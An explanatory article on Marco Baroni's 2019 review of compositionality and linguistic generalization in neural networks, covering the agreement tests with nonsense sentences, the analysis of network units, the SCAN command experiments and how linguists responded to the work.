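# Marco Baroni's review "Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks"

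## The question the review asked, and the ideas and networks behind it

*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), a review by the computational linguist Marco Baroni, examines how artificial neural networks handle sentences that were not in their training data. These networks are programs that learn a task by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. At the time, Baroni held posts at the Catalan Institute for Advanced Studies and Research, Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona and Facebook's AI research laboratory. He posted the review in March 2019 and revised it in June. The journal version, Baroni (2020), appeared in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, volume 375, number 1791, in a theme issue called "Towards mechanistic models of meaning composition". Andrea Martin and Giosuè Baggio edited the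 issue. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *How minds make meaning*, they hoped that a definite model of how the brain makes meaning was within reach.

Baroni argues that modern networks make subtle grammatical generalizations without systematic rules of composition. He concludes that linguists and cognitive scientists should study how they do this, because it may reveal ways of dealing with new sentences that do not depend on such rules. He co-authored most of the experiments he relies on, so he is reviewing the field as a participant.

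### Productivity, compositionality and systematicity

Productivity is the capacity to produce and understand an unlimited number of new expressions. Almost all linguists explain it by compositionality, the principle that speakers build larger expressions and their meanings by combining simpler parts according to rules. Baroni illustrates this with the English prefix *super-*. Anyone who knows that it attaches to an adjective to form another adjective can understand *super-good*, *super-super-good* and so on without end.

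Rules of this kind work like functions in algebra, with slots that any item of the right type can fill, so a rule applies in the same way to every such item. This property is called systematicity. In the standard example, which Baroni takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, anyone who knows the rules needed to understand "John loves Mary" must also understand "Mary loves John".

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the same debate, recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans about how to tell whether a speaker has such rules. A tiny language has ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred possible sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another has learned each sentence as a separate fact. The two are indistinguishable on those hundred sentences. But if both hear a new name in a single sentence,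 only the speaker with the rule can use it with the other nine predicates. Researchers test networks in much the same way, by holding back certain combinations during training and asking for them afterwards.

Philosophers and linguists usually define compositionality as the principle that the meaning of an expression is a function of the meanings of its parts and the rules that combine them. Baroni uses the term more broadly, to include the rules of syntax, which let a speaker judge that a nonsense sentence is grammatical without knowing what it could mean. He gives two reasons. First, many theorists regard compositionality as a mark of human thought in general, and researchers have tested networks for it on tasks that involve neither meaning nor language. Second, building a complex meaning requires composing syntax and semantics in parallel, so a system that lacks composition in the broad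 sense cannot have it in the narrow one. The broader definition also lets him treat experiments on grammar and on executing commands as evidence on the same question.

Baroni also separates productivity from systematic composition. People reason about new instances of a concept by their similarity to familiar ones. This reasoning extends to new cases, though it is probably too fuzzy for strict rules to capture. A language might work in a similar way. The linguist Charles Hockett conjectured that at an early stage of language, speakers formed new expressions by blending whole, unanalysed ones in inconsistent ways. Neither example is strong evidence, since the first lies outside language and the second is a guess about prehistory, but they show that a system could be productive without being systematic. The rest of Baroni's argument depends on that possibility.

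### The challenge to neural networks

Critics of neural networks had argued that the two go together. In the 1980s, a movement called connectionism proposed that the mind is a network of simple units that works without operating on structured symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, replied with an argument from productivity: a finite mind that can think indefinitely many thoughts must build them out of parts. They did not rely on this argument, because a connectionist could deny that human capacities are unlimited. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, leaders of the movement, had in effect done so by pointing out how badly people cope with a sentence like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved".

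Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued for the same conclusion from a weaker premise, systematicity. Someone who has memorized a phrase book, they noted, might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, and can think both thoughts. The obvious explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, and that each part contributes roughly the same meaning to both. Connectionist networks, as Fodor and Pylyshyn described them, have no such parts. The existence of a node for one thought doesn't determine which other nodes exist, so a network could represent the thought that John loves the girl without being able to represent the thought that the girl loves John.

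Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that the mind is not a connectionist network at the cognitive level, the level at which its states represent things in the world. The brain might still be such a network, with neurons that implement a symbolic system much as a computer's circuits implement a program. Connectionist models would then describe how thinking is implemented without changing the theory of thinking itself. Russin and colleagues present this as a dilemma for connectionists, whose models either fail to match human behaviour or match it only by implementing the symbols they were meant to replace. They also report an objection by the philosopher David Chalmers. Even a network that implements a symbolic system has the features that Fodor and Pylyshyn blame for the failure, so their argument, if sound, would prove that this network is unsystematic too, which nobody believes.

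The psychologist Gary Marcus made the challenge more precise by asking what networks can learn rather than what they can represent. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, gives a small example. A learner sees four inputs, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with an identical output. When asked what output goes with 1111, people answer 1111 because they have picked up the rule "copy the input". But the last digit was 0 in every training example, so 1110 fits the evidence equally well, and some networks give that answer.

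The reason is that back-propagation, the standard way to train such networks, compares the network's output with the correct one and corrects the connections to each output unit separately. In the example, the unit for the last digit learns only to stay off, and it gains nothing from what the other three units learn about copying. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, concluded that the networks then in favour cannot extend a universal rule beyond their "training space", the range of features that the training examples cover. Adding more examples of the same kind, or more units in the middle of the network, would not help. People can extend such a rule from very little evidence. People who are told that W X H becomes H X W, and that H K X becomes X K H, turn S O C into C O S at once. In experiments by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes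 to syllables in a pattern such as *ga na ga* or *li ti li*, and afterwards distinguished that pattern from others in syllables they had not heard before.

Marcus exempted networks designed to manipulate variables. A single input unit joined to a single output unit by a connection of strength 1 will copy any number, and in his view it does so by implementing a rule. In *Relations between Variables* he rejects the claim that networks cannot represent rules. He denied that the usual designs could learn such rules from examples. Baroni reduces this to the remark that neural networks are not thought capable of acquiring systematic rules.

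Baroni writes that the critics "probably assumed" this incapacity would severely limit what networks could do with natural language in practice. That guess fits Marcus better than Fodor and Pylyshyn, who were arguing about the mind and granted that networks can realize virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs, though often only with very large numbers of units. Marcus did draw practical conclusions in *Deep Learning* (2018), a critique of the new generation of networks. He counted translation among their successes but held that they generalize well only when trained on a great deal of data, and only to cases similar to those in training. He argued that because they don't represent sentence structure directly, they rely on proxies such as a word's position, which he called ultimately inadequate. People, he pointed out, can learn a new word from a definition alone. Anyone told that a *schmister*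 is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can work out at once who has one.

Part of Marcus's evidence in 2018 was an experiment by Brenden Lake and Baroni in which networks failed to combine familiar commands in new ways. Marcus and Baroni therefore agree about the failure, and Baroni also reports the argument that a lack of compositionality is one reason networks need so much data. They disagree about what else the failure implies. Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma does not allow for a device that is very good at language but has no systematic rules, and Baroni thinks such devices now exist.

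### Engineering systems as objects of comparison

By 2019, neural networks powered Google Translate and its rival DeepL, and OpenAI had just caused a controversy by withholding a language model because it feared the model could be used to mass-produce realistic fake text. The debate of the 1980s and 1990s had relied on small experiments and on speculation about whether networks would ever process language at scale. Baroni considers that question settled and asks how networks achieve what they do and what causes the surprising failures that remain.

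Many early connectionists built their networks as models of mental processes and worried about psychological plausibility, whereas engineers tune modern networks for better translations. Baroni thinks it unlikely that modern networks closely mimic human processing, but he argues that cognitive scientists can learn from them by treating the work as comparative psychology, an idea he credits to the psychologist Michael McCloskey. In *Networks and Theories*, McCloskey (1991) had argued that connectionist networks are neither theories of cognition nor simulations of theories, but may still help researchers develop theories. Biologists study monkey calls to learn what is peculiar to human language, without assuming that monkeys have language. Similarly, researchers can study a network that performs a linguistic task to learn one way a computing device can do it, and study its errors to learn something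 about what the task demands.

The analogy supports only a limited conclusion. If a network masters some piece of grammar without rules, then rules are not necessary for it, and we cannot argue that people must have them because nothing else would work. People may still have rules, but finding out requires evidence about people.

### How the networks work

Baroni attributes much of the progress of the 2010s to larger training sets, more computing power and better optimization methods. These made it practical to train networks by next-word prediction, the first of the four developments he describes. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word of a text by assigning a probability to each candidate, based on the words before it. Training slightly adjusts the network's connection strengths, or weights, to make the word that actually follows more probable next time. The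 text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything, and engineers can later adapt the trained network to other tasks. Baroni also finds the method cognitively interesting, because children in many cultures hear a great deal of raw language and because prediction is central to cognition. He grants that human learners do more than predict.

The older design for this task is the recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state forward. The state is a list of numbers. At step *t* the network computes a new state *h*ₜ from the current word *x*ₜ and the previous state:

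*h*ₜ = *f*(*W x*ₜ + *U h*ₜ₋₁)

Here *W* and *U* are tables of learned weights and *f* is a non-linear function. The network predicts the next word from *h*ₜ. Everything it keeps from the earlier text has to fit into that one state, which changes with each new word.

Gates, the second development, control the alteration. Two kinds of recurrent network have them, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs). In simplified form, a gate computes a number *g* between 0 and 1 for each unit at each step, and the unit's new value is

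*g* × (the newly computed value) + (1 − *g*) × (the old value).

When *g* is near 0, the unit keeps its stored value, and when *g* is near 1, it updates that value with the new word. Other gates control how much a stored value contributes to the current output. The network learns its gates' weights along with all its other weights, so a unit can keep one piece of information, such as that the subject of the sentence was plural, while the network reads many other words.

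Some tasks, such as translation, turn one sequence into another. Producing one output word for each input word works badly for them, because a translation may need a different word order or a different number of words. In an encoder-decoder network, the encoder reads the whole input sequence, and its last state becomes the starting state of the decoder, which then produces the output one item at a time. This design is very general, and Baroni mentions networks of this type that convert instructions into actions and sentences into representations of their meaning.

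In the basic encoder-decoder network, the decoder receives the input only through the encoder's last state. Attention removes this bottleneck. The network stores the encoder's state at every step, and before producing each word, the decoder compares its current state with all the stored ones. These comparisons produce weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the stored states. In Baroni's example, a network translating from Italian into Catalan has just written *com* ("how"). For the next word, it may give the most weight to the stored state for whatever follows *come* in the Italian sentence. The network learns these correspondences in training, without anyone programming them.

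In 2017 engineers took the idea further with the Transformer, a network without recurrence that relies on attention to relate the words of a text to one another. Russin and colleagues explain the mechanism in terms of three lists of numbers, or vectors, that the network computes for each position in the text. The query expresses what information the position needs, the key what information it has to offer, and the value the content it will pass on. If the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* collect these vectors for all positions, and *d* is the length of a key, then

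Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

The product *QK*ᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and each position receives the weighted average of the values. When a Transformer processes a verb, it can therefore use information directly from the verb's subject many words earlier, whereas a recurrent network has to carry that information through every step in between. Baroni noted in 2019 that the most successful models at the time did not use recurrence, and Transformers have since replaced the recurrent networks that provided most of his evidence.

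## Agreement in nonsense sentences, and how linguists received the work, 2018 to 2025

A network that predicts text well may have learned grammar, or only which words tend to occur together. Long-distance agreement is a good test of which it has learned. In "the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks", the verb is singular because its subject is *girl*, even though the plural *friends* is right next to it. Reliably choosing the right form seems to require knowing which noun is the subject, which depends on the structure of the sentence.

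In 2016 Tal Linzen and two colleagues reported that LSTMs could choose the right verb form if researchers trained them specifically to make that choice, but that ordinary language models did much worse. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, including Linzen and Baroni, gave more carefully tuned language models a stricter test.

### The nonsense test

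The team trained LSTM language models on samples of Wikipedia text in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian. For the test, they took real sentences in which at least three words separate two agreeing words. They replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form, but kept words such as *the* and *which*. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They made nine nonsense sentences from each real one.

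Baroni gives the example "I realize the wars on which I should revise your hunt understand/understands". The network reads as far as *hunt* and assigns a probability to each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary. The researchers look up only two of them. The subject of the missing verb is *wars*, so the network succeeds if

P(*understand* | the words up to *hunt*) > P(*understands* | the words up to *hunt*).

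Neither form has to be the most likely next word, and neither ever was in the nonsense sentences. A network guessing at random would be right half the time.

Nonsense sentences are useful because the meaning of a real sentence can help a network choose the right verb form. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose *bark* over *barks* because its training text often mentions dogs barking but never a neighbourhood barking. It has no such evidence for a sentence about wars understanding things, so it has to use the grammatical form of the words and their arrangement.

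| Language | Real sentences | Nonsense sentences | Nonsense, LSTM limited to five-word windows | Nonsense, always choosing the commoner form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.0% | 74.1% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 63.1% |
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% | 78.0% | 54.1% |
| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% | 85.7% | 54.0% |

The full LSTM beat every simpler method in all four languages. Its margin over the five-word version was large in English but only three points in Russian, so much of the Russian success didn't require a long memory. The shortest test items just fit into five words. The English result is based on only 41 real sentences of two kinds. Gulordava and colleagues suspect that English is hard because its words have few grammatical endings and many words can be either a noun or a verb.

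For Italian, the team also gave the test to native speakers online. People chose the right form in 88.4% of the nonsense sentences and 94.5% of the real ones, while the network did so in 85.5% and 92.1%. People and networks also tended to do worse on the same sentences. Both went wrong on a phrase meaning "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", where they made *pedestrian* agree with *rules*. This is arguably a different reading of the phrase rather than a failure of grammar, which suggests that some of the errors made by both people and networks come from the test.

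### Shortcuts

Using random words prevents a network from relying on memorized phrases, but it could still choose the right verb form with a crude rule about position. In Baroni's example, *wars* is the first noun, so a network that copied the number of the first noun onto every later verb would also pick *understand*, without identifying the subject. Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues raised this problem in a 2018 poster. According to Baroni's 2022 chapter *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, they found that in some constructions LSTMs do make the verb agree with the first noun even when it isn't the subject.

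The review cites a second paper for the same objection, but that paper found a different shortcut. *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (Linzen and Leonard, 2018) compared people with LSTMs trained directly on verb number. Both made more mistakes when a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb. People did slightly better when that noun was inside a relative clause ("The demo tape that promoted the rock singers") than in a simpler phrase ("The demo tape from the popular rock singers"). The networks did much worse with the relative clause, choosing the wrong verb in up to 30% of cases.

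To find out why, Linzen and Leonard varied the length of the clause, as in "The lion that the tigers" and "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers". The next verb belongs to *tigers*, which comes immediately before it in both versions, so the extra words should make no difference. But the longer the clause was, the more often the networks predicted a singular verb, agreeing with *lion*. They had apparently learned that relative clauses are usually short, and after a few words they behaved as if the clause had ended. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary text, but it is not a rule of grammar.

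Language models also had trouble with such material. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) tested an LSTM language model on pairs of English sentences covering a range of grammatical phenomena, and it performed poorly on many of them. The good average scores on the nonsense test therefore did not establish how the networks reached their answers.

### Inside the network

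Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined how Gulordava's English network keeps track of number. They switched off its 1,300 recurrent units one at a time by fixing each unit's activity at zero. Two units stood out. Without one of them, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without the other, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. The first unit carries the information that the subject is plural, and the second that it is singular. Accuracy hardly fell on easy sentences, where the verb is next to the subject or separated from it only by an adverb or two, because other units also register number. However, those other units switch to the number of each new noun as it arrives.

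A number unit is useful only if it stores the number of the right noun and holds it until the right verb. That depends on its gates, so Lakretz and colleagues searched for units that might control them. They trained a simple statistical model to predict, from the network's activity, how many phrases were still open at each word of a sentence, and examined the units that contributed most to the prediction. One of them becomes active at the subject and stays active until the subject's verb, even if another clause with its own verb comes in between, and then its activity drops sharply. It has exceptionally strong connections to both number units, and while it is active, it pushes their gates toward keeping the stored number and blocking new input.

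Baroni concludes that the network has "genuine grammatical processing mechanisms" and does not simply rely on surface heuristics. Lakretz and colleagues more cautiously say that heuristics cannot entirely explain the network's agreement, and that it has "to some extent" learned to use structure. Their claim fits the evidence better. The constructed sentences in their study all begin with the subject, so a network that only copied the first noun's number would also have passed, and the case against copying depends on the unit that tracks structure. The short-range units are a heuristic, and they may cause many of the errors, since the long-range number units were almost always right even when the network chose the wrong verb.

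More direct evidence came from Italian. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested sentences such as "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", where the subject of the last verb is neither the first noun nor the nearest one. The network made almost no errors, even when the son and the friend differed in number, which it could not have done by copying the number of the first noun. Its main number unit stored the number of *son*, reset after *says* and then stored the number of *friend*.

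### A prediction about nested sentences

Since so few units carry grammatical number over long distances, the mechanism should fail when a sentence requires it to store the number of two nouns at once. An example from Baroni's chapter is "The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired". The network stores "singular" at *kid* and has to hold it until *is*, so the long-distance units are already occupied when *dogs* arrives. At the inner verb, the network has to rely on its short-distance units, which track the most recent noun, *toy*, and so it should prefer the wrong form, *likes*. At the outer verb, it can use the stored "singular" to choose *is* correctly. The prediction is surprising because *kid* is much further from *is* than *dogs* is from *like*.

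The Italian network behaved as predicted. It did worse than chance on the inner verb and better than chance on the outer one when the sentence had a phrase like "near the toy" and its two subjects differed in number. Baroni attributes the error to the nearest noun, while Lakretz and colleagues think the number of the outer subject carries over to the inner verb. The example fits both explanations, since *kid* and *toy* are both singular.

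The team then tested 61 Italian students, who watched sentences appear one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed a violation. Like the network, the students missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed just above chance on the inner verb (p = 0.028). The network did very badly when the inner clause was lengthened, and the team also predicted that people would have markedly more trouble with the longer clause, but the difference was not statistically significant.

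Baroni says the parallel suggests people may also track agreement with a sparse mechanism. This seems too generous, because the failed prediction was the one that followed most directly from the shortage of number units. The experiment does show that studying a network can lead to a new and non-obvious finding about people. The finding also fits poorly with one family of psychological theories, in which number information travels up the sentence structure from a distracting noun, because in these sentences the distracting subject is already higher than the verb it interferes with.

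OpenAI's GPT-2, a Transformer, has the same problem. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of the model on English versions of the sentences. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb when it directly followed its subject. Adding three words between them, such as "near the cabinet", pushed all four below chance in one condition, where a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns. They remained above chance on the outer verb. LSTMs show the same pattern, but the cause can hardly be the same, because Transformers don't use recurrence, and the team did not propose a mechanism.

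Later work casts doubt on the contrast with people. The students in Milan had instructions, a training session and feedback after every sentence, whereas the networks had no such preparation. In a 2024 paper, Lampinen made the comparison fairer by putting a few example sentences before each test item. A large language model then outperformed people on almost all the nested structures, as *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) recounts. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people perform near chance the first few times they encounter the difficult structures, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). GPT-2's failure therefore doesn't show a limit on Transformers in general.

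Choosing the right verb form is also easier than working out who did what to whom. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) asked six large language models comprehension questions about 360 nested sentences. As the nesting deepened, their answers got worse and the performance gap between plausible and implausible sentences widened. This suggests that the models relied on what usually happens in the world, a cue that the nonsense test removes.

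### Why linguists paid little attention

By 2021 many computational linguists were running experiments like these, and Baroni checked whether theoretical linguists had noticed. Of the 514 citations Google Scholar listed for Linzen's 2016 paper, he found only 6 from theoretical linguistics, even on a generous definition. Three of those were opinion pieces, one of them by Linzen himself. By comparison, 4 citations came from computational agriculture. Baroni also checked the references of 37 recent papers on LingBuzz, an archive for linguistics papers, and found none to deep learning. The counts are rough, and he notes that Google Scholar missed at least one book that discusses Linzen's paper at length, but they still support his point that theoretical linguists had paid this work little attention.

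Baroni puts much of the blame on his own field. When researchers explained why their results mattered, they usually treated networks as blank slates. They argued that if a learner with no built-in grammar can pick up agreement from text, perhaps children don't need an innate grammar either. Baroni had already objected in the review that gates, attention and separate encoders are substantial built-in structure. In the chapter he supports this objection with an experiment from Kharitonov and Chaabouni's *What they do when in doubt* (2020).

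They trained several kinds of network on just four examples. In a shortened version, the examples are:

- aabaa → b
- bbabb → a
- aaaaa → a
- bbbbb → b

The rule could be "give the middle letter", which depends on the structure of the string, or "give the third letter", which depends only on counting from the left. A longer string such as aaabaaa distinguishes the two rules, since its middle letter is b and its third letter is a. The training data favours neither rule, so any consistent preference must come from the network's design.

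Convolutional networks, which process a sequence through small sliding windows, followed the counting rule in all 100 training runs. Transformers followed the middle-letter rule perfectly in 69 runs and the counting rule in none. Baroni reports that the designs split evenly between the two rules, with LSTMs without attention favoring counting. But in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's results, those LSTMs also lean towards the middle-letter rule, though they seldom follow it perfectly, and only the convolutional network favors counting. This correction doesn't weaken Baroni's argument, which requires only that networks with different designs generalize differently from the same data.

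Baroni proposes that if networks aren't blank slates, linguists should treat them as theories. Before training, a network design is a general theory that defines a space of possible grammars. Once trained on Italian, for example, the network is a grammar of Italian, because it predicts which sentences speakers will accept. He names two obstacles. The first is that researchers aren't committed to any particular design, and they switch designs more casually than a linguist could switch theories and still be taken seriously. At a 2018 workshop on analysing networks, 12 of the 13 relevant papers studied LSTMs. Two years later all 9 studied Transformers, and none gave a reason other than that Transformers had become standard.

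The second obstacle is that hardly anyone knows how the networks produce their behaviour. Most studies check whether a network has learned a pattern that linguists already understand, whereas a good theory predicts something new. The work on nested sentences did produce a new prediction, but it took about four years, and by then many engineers considered the LSTM obsolete.

Baroni conjectures that networks will complement symbolic theories rather than replace them. Symbolic theories handle recursive structure elegantly, while networks should do better where language is fuzzy, as with words that have several related meanings. If so, he concedes, the field's concentration on agreement "might be misguided", even though agreement is the review's main evidence that networks have grammatical competence.

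### Replies from linguists

By 2025 linguists were no longer ignoring the subject. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi had argued in 2023 that large language models are themselves theories of language, and the resulting dispute filled a special issue of the *Italian Journal of Linguistics*. Chesi wrote the closing paper, *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling* (2025). He works in generative linguistics, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, and calls Baroni's proposal "entirely reasonable". Generative linguists distinguish an adult's grammar from the innate device that lets a child acquire it. Chesi sees the same distinction between a trained network and its design, and thinks critics who attack only the trained models miss the point.

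Most of the other contributors were less friendly. Almost all of them held that simulating language is different from explaining it, and several added that a mechanism nobody can understand doesn't count as a theory. This objection restates Baroni's second obstacle as a matter of principle. Its strength depends on how much studies like those of Lakretz and colleagues can eventually make understandable. Chesi responds by proposing to measure explanation by how compact a theory is and how efficiently it can learn from realistic data.

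Others objected that neural networks can in principle compute almost anything, so they rule nothing out. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, had already given this objection some experimental support by showing that recurrent networks also learn number agreement in sentence structures that no human language has and that people struggle to process. If a network's design defines a space of possible grammars, the space for these networks is too large. Chesi replies that unrestricted rewriting rules, the starting point of Chomsky's work, can also compute anything, and that the achievement lay in finding the right restrictions. This reply leaves Baroni's proposal tenable, but it implies that an off-the-shelf LSTM is at best a poor theory.

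It is also difficult to say what a network's probabilities represent. People recognize that "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical even though they struggle to understand it, and they may say "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" although they know it is wrong. Linguists therefore distinguish what speakers know from how well they perform. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues, against Piantadosi, that language models have no such division. More time or working memory would help a person with the first sentence, but there is no reason to expect the same of a model. The argument is also relevant to Baroni's review, because he wants a trained network to predict what an idealized speaker would accept, and agreement tests take the network's prediction to be the form to which it gives the higher probability.

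Chesi's remedy is to build linguists' ideas into the networks. Chesi and colleagues altered the gates of a recurrent network to imitate Merge, the operation that joins two elements into a larger one in Chomsky's recent theory, and trained it on the kind of speech children hear. It barely reached the baseline on a standard set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. Within each type of construction, however, it made the same choice more than 80% of the time, choosing the grammatical sentence for some types and the ungrammatical one for others. Chesi counts this as a degree of linguistic coherence, but where the network reliably chose the ungrammatical sentence, it had still learned the wrong rule.

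## The SCAN experiments on composing commands, 2017 to 2019

Baroni turns to an artificial language because choosing the right verb form doesn't reveal whether a network has rules of composition. The language is small enough for researchers to write down every rule and control which combinations appear in training. Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced this language, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It consists of commands such as "jump twice", which an encoder-decoder network has to translate into sequences of actions.

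### The rules of the language

SCAN has 13 words and six actions. In the rules below, *u* stands for one of the verbs *walk*, *look*, *run* and *jump*, and *x* and *y* stand for phrases.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| *u* | the matching action, such as WALK |
| turn right | RTURN |
| *u* right | RTURN, then *u* |
| *u* opposite right | RTURN RTURN, then *u* |
| *u* around right | RTURN and *u*, four times over |
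| *x* twice, *x* thrice | *x* two or three times |
| *x* and *y* | *x*, then *y* |
| *x* after *y* | *y*, then *x* |

The rules for *left* are the same, with LTURN in place of RTURN. Take the command "jump around right after walk twice":

1. *After* reverses the order of the two halves, so the actions for "walk twice" come first.
2. "Walk twice" gives WALK WALK.
3. "Jump around right" gives RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP.
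4. The whole command gives WALK WALK RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP.

The network has to produce all ten actions in this order. A single wrong or missing action makes the whole answer wrong, so a network that guesses scores practically zero. The language has only 20,910 commands because no phrase can grow without limit. But anyone who knows the rules and learns one new verb can immediately carry out every command that contains it.

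### Three splits and their results

The random split puts 80% of the commands in the training set and the rest in the test set. Every test command is new, but its parts are usually familiar. For example, a network tested on "look around left twice and jump right twice" has already seen both halves in other commands. Lake and Baroni's best LSTM got 99.8% right, and a similar LSTM reached about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. Even when the training set held only 2% of the commands, it included every test phrase without *and* or *after*, eight times on average, so the network mainly had to join familiar phrases.

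In the jump split, the training set contains "jump" by itself and every command without *jump*. The test set contains all the longer commands with *jump*. Lake and Baroni compare this to a person who learns a new verb, *dax*, and immediately understands "dax twice". Their best network scored 1.2%. When they held back "turn left" in the same way, the best network scored 90.3%, probably because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left". It therefore appeared in many training sequences, whereas JUMP appeared only alone. Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. For example, one could execute "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

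*Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) introduced the around-right split. The training set includes *around* with *left*, and *right* in every other kind of phrase, but never *around* with *right*. A network that has learned that *left* and *right* work alike should be able to handle commands containing *around right*.

Two further studies tried other networks. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, repeated Lake and Baroni's tests and used separate validation data to decide when to stop training. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, took a convolutional network designed for translation and trained it on SCAN.

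| Network | Random | Jump | Around-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.8% (Lake and Baroni) | 1.2% (Lake and Baroni) | 2.5% (Loula and colleagues) |
| GRU with attention (Bastings and colleagues) | 100% | 12.5% | not tested |
| Convolutional network (Dessì and Baroni) | 100% | 69.2% | 56.7% |

For recurrent networks, the review reports 100%, 12.5% and 2.5%. These figures combine results from a GRU and an LSTM, and the LSTM scores in the table come from three differently configured networks. These differences matter little for the conclusion, because every recurrent network did badly on the jump and around-right splits.

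Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations, Dessì and Baroni about 2,500, and both pairs reported the scores of whichever did best on the test itself. Choosing scores this way makes the LSTM's failures more convincing and the convolutional network's success a little less so. The convolutional configuration that did best across all three splits scored 60.7% on jump and 53.3% on around-right.

Baroni also leaves out a test in which the answers are longer than any in the training set. The best recurrent network scored 20.8%, and the convolutional network scored close to zero because it could not represent positions beyond the lengths in its training data.

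### Partial success without partial rules

The convolutional network's scores don't fit a simple division between networks that have rules and networks that don't. Dessì and Baroni first supposed that it had learned some of the rules. It might, for example, have learned how *twice* works but not *thrice*. It would then execute "jump twice" but fail on "jump thrice", and its errors would cluster on commands with particular words.

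They found no such clusters. Commands failed at roughly the same rate whichever words they contained. The network executed "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run". It executed "run around right" correctly but stopped too early on "walk around right". Since *walk* and *run* behave identically everywhere in SCAN, a rule with a slot for any verb could not treat them differently.

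Baroni infers that the network shows no trace of systematicity. The error pattern is evidence against the network having mastered some of the rules. It is weaker evidence against the network having learned rules that it applies unreliably, because random slips in applying a correct rule would also spread evenly over the words. Dessì and Baroni are more cautious in their own paper, suggesting that the line between statistical pattern matching and symbolic composition may be less sharp than people in the debate assume.

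### Is the test fair?

A network that has seen "jump" only on its own could reasonably treat it as a different kind of word, one that doesn't combine with others, since nothing in the training data rules this out. Lake and Baroni's measurements suggest that something like this happened. They compared the encoder's final states for different commands, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The state for "run" was close to those for "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" scored only 0.15. Loula and colleagues accept that this is arguably a problem of learning a new word quickly rather than a failure to compose.

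The around-right split avoids the problem, because the network has learned all the words well. The LSTM's 2.5% is therefore better evidence than its 1.2% on the jump split. When Loula and colleagues held back only "jump around right" and left in the same phrase with the other verbs, accuracy was 98.4%. So the LSTM could put another verb into a phrase it had learned, but it couldn't work out the phrase from *around* and *right*. Length alone doesn't explain this, because accuracy was still only 23.5% when they held back the shorter phrases "run right", "jump right" and so on, but kept "run opposite right".

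Lake and Baroni responded differently to the worry about *jump*, adding some longer commands with *jump* to the training set as evidence that it was an ordinary verb. The network's accuracy on the remaining commands was 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. They argue that a learner with rules would go from failure to success abruptly, so the gradual rise points to a different kind of generalization, powerful but dependent on many examples.

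That slowness came partly from the particular networks and how Lake and Baroni trained them. Bastings and colleagues' GRU with attention went from 12.5% to 58.2% after one added command, 88.0% after 8 and 99.6% after 32. A gradual rise is also ambiguous, because a learner with perfect rules might still need several examples before it treated *jump* as a verb. Accuracy also rose gradually in the around-right split, which is harder to explain this way because the network had known every word from the start. Loula and colleagues added commands with "look around right" and tested "jump around right". Accuracy was about 70% after 64 added commands and peaked after 512.

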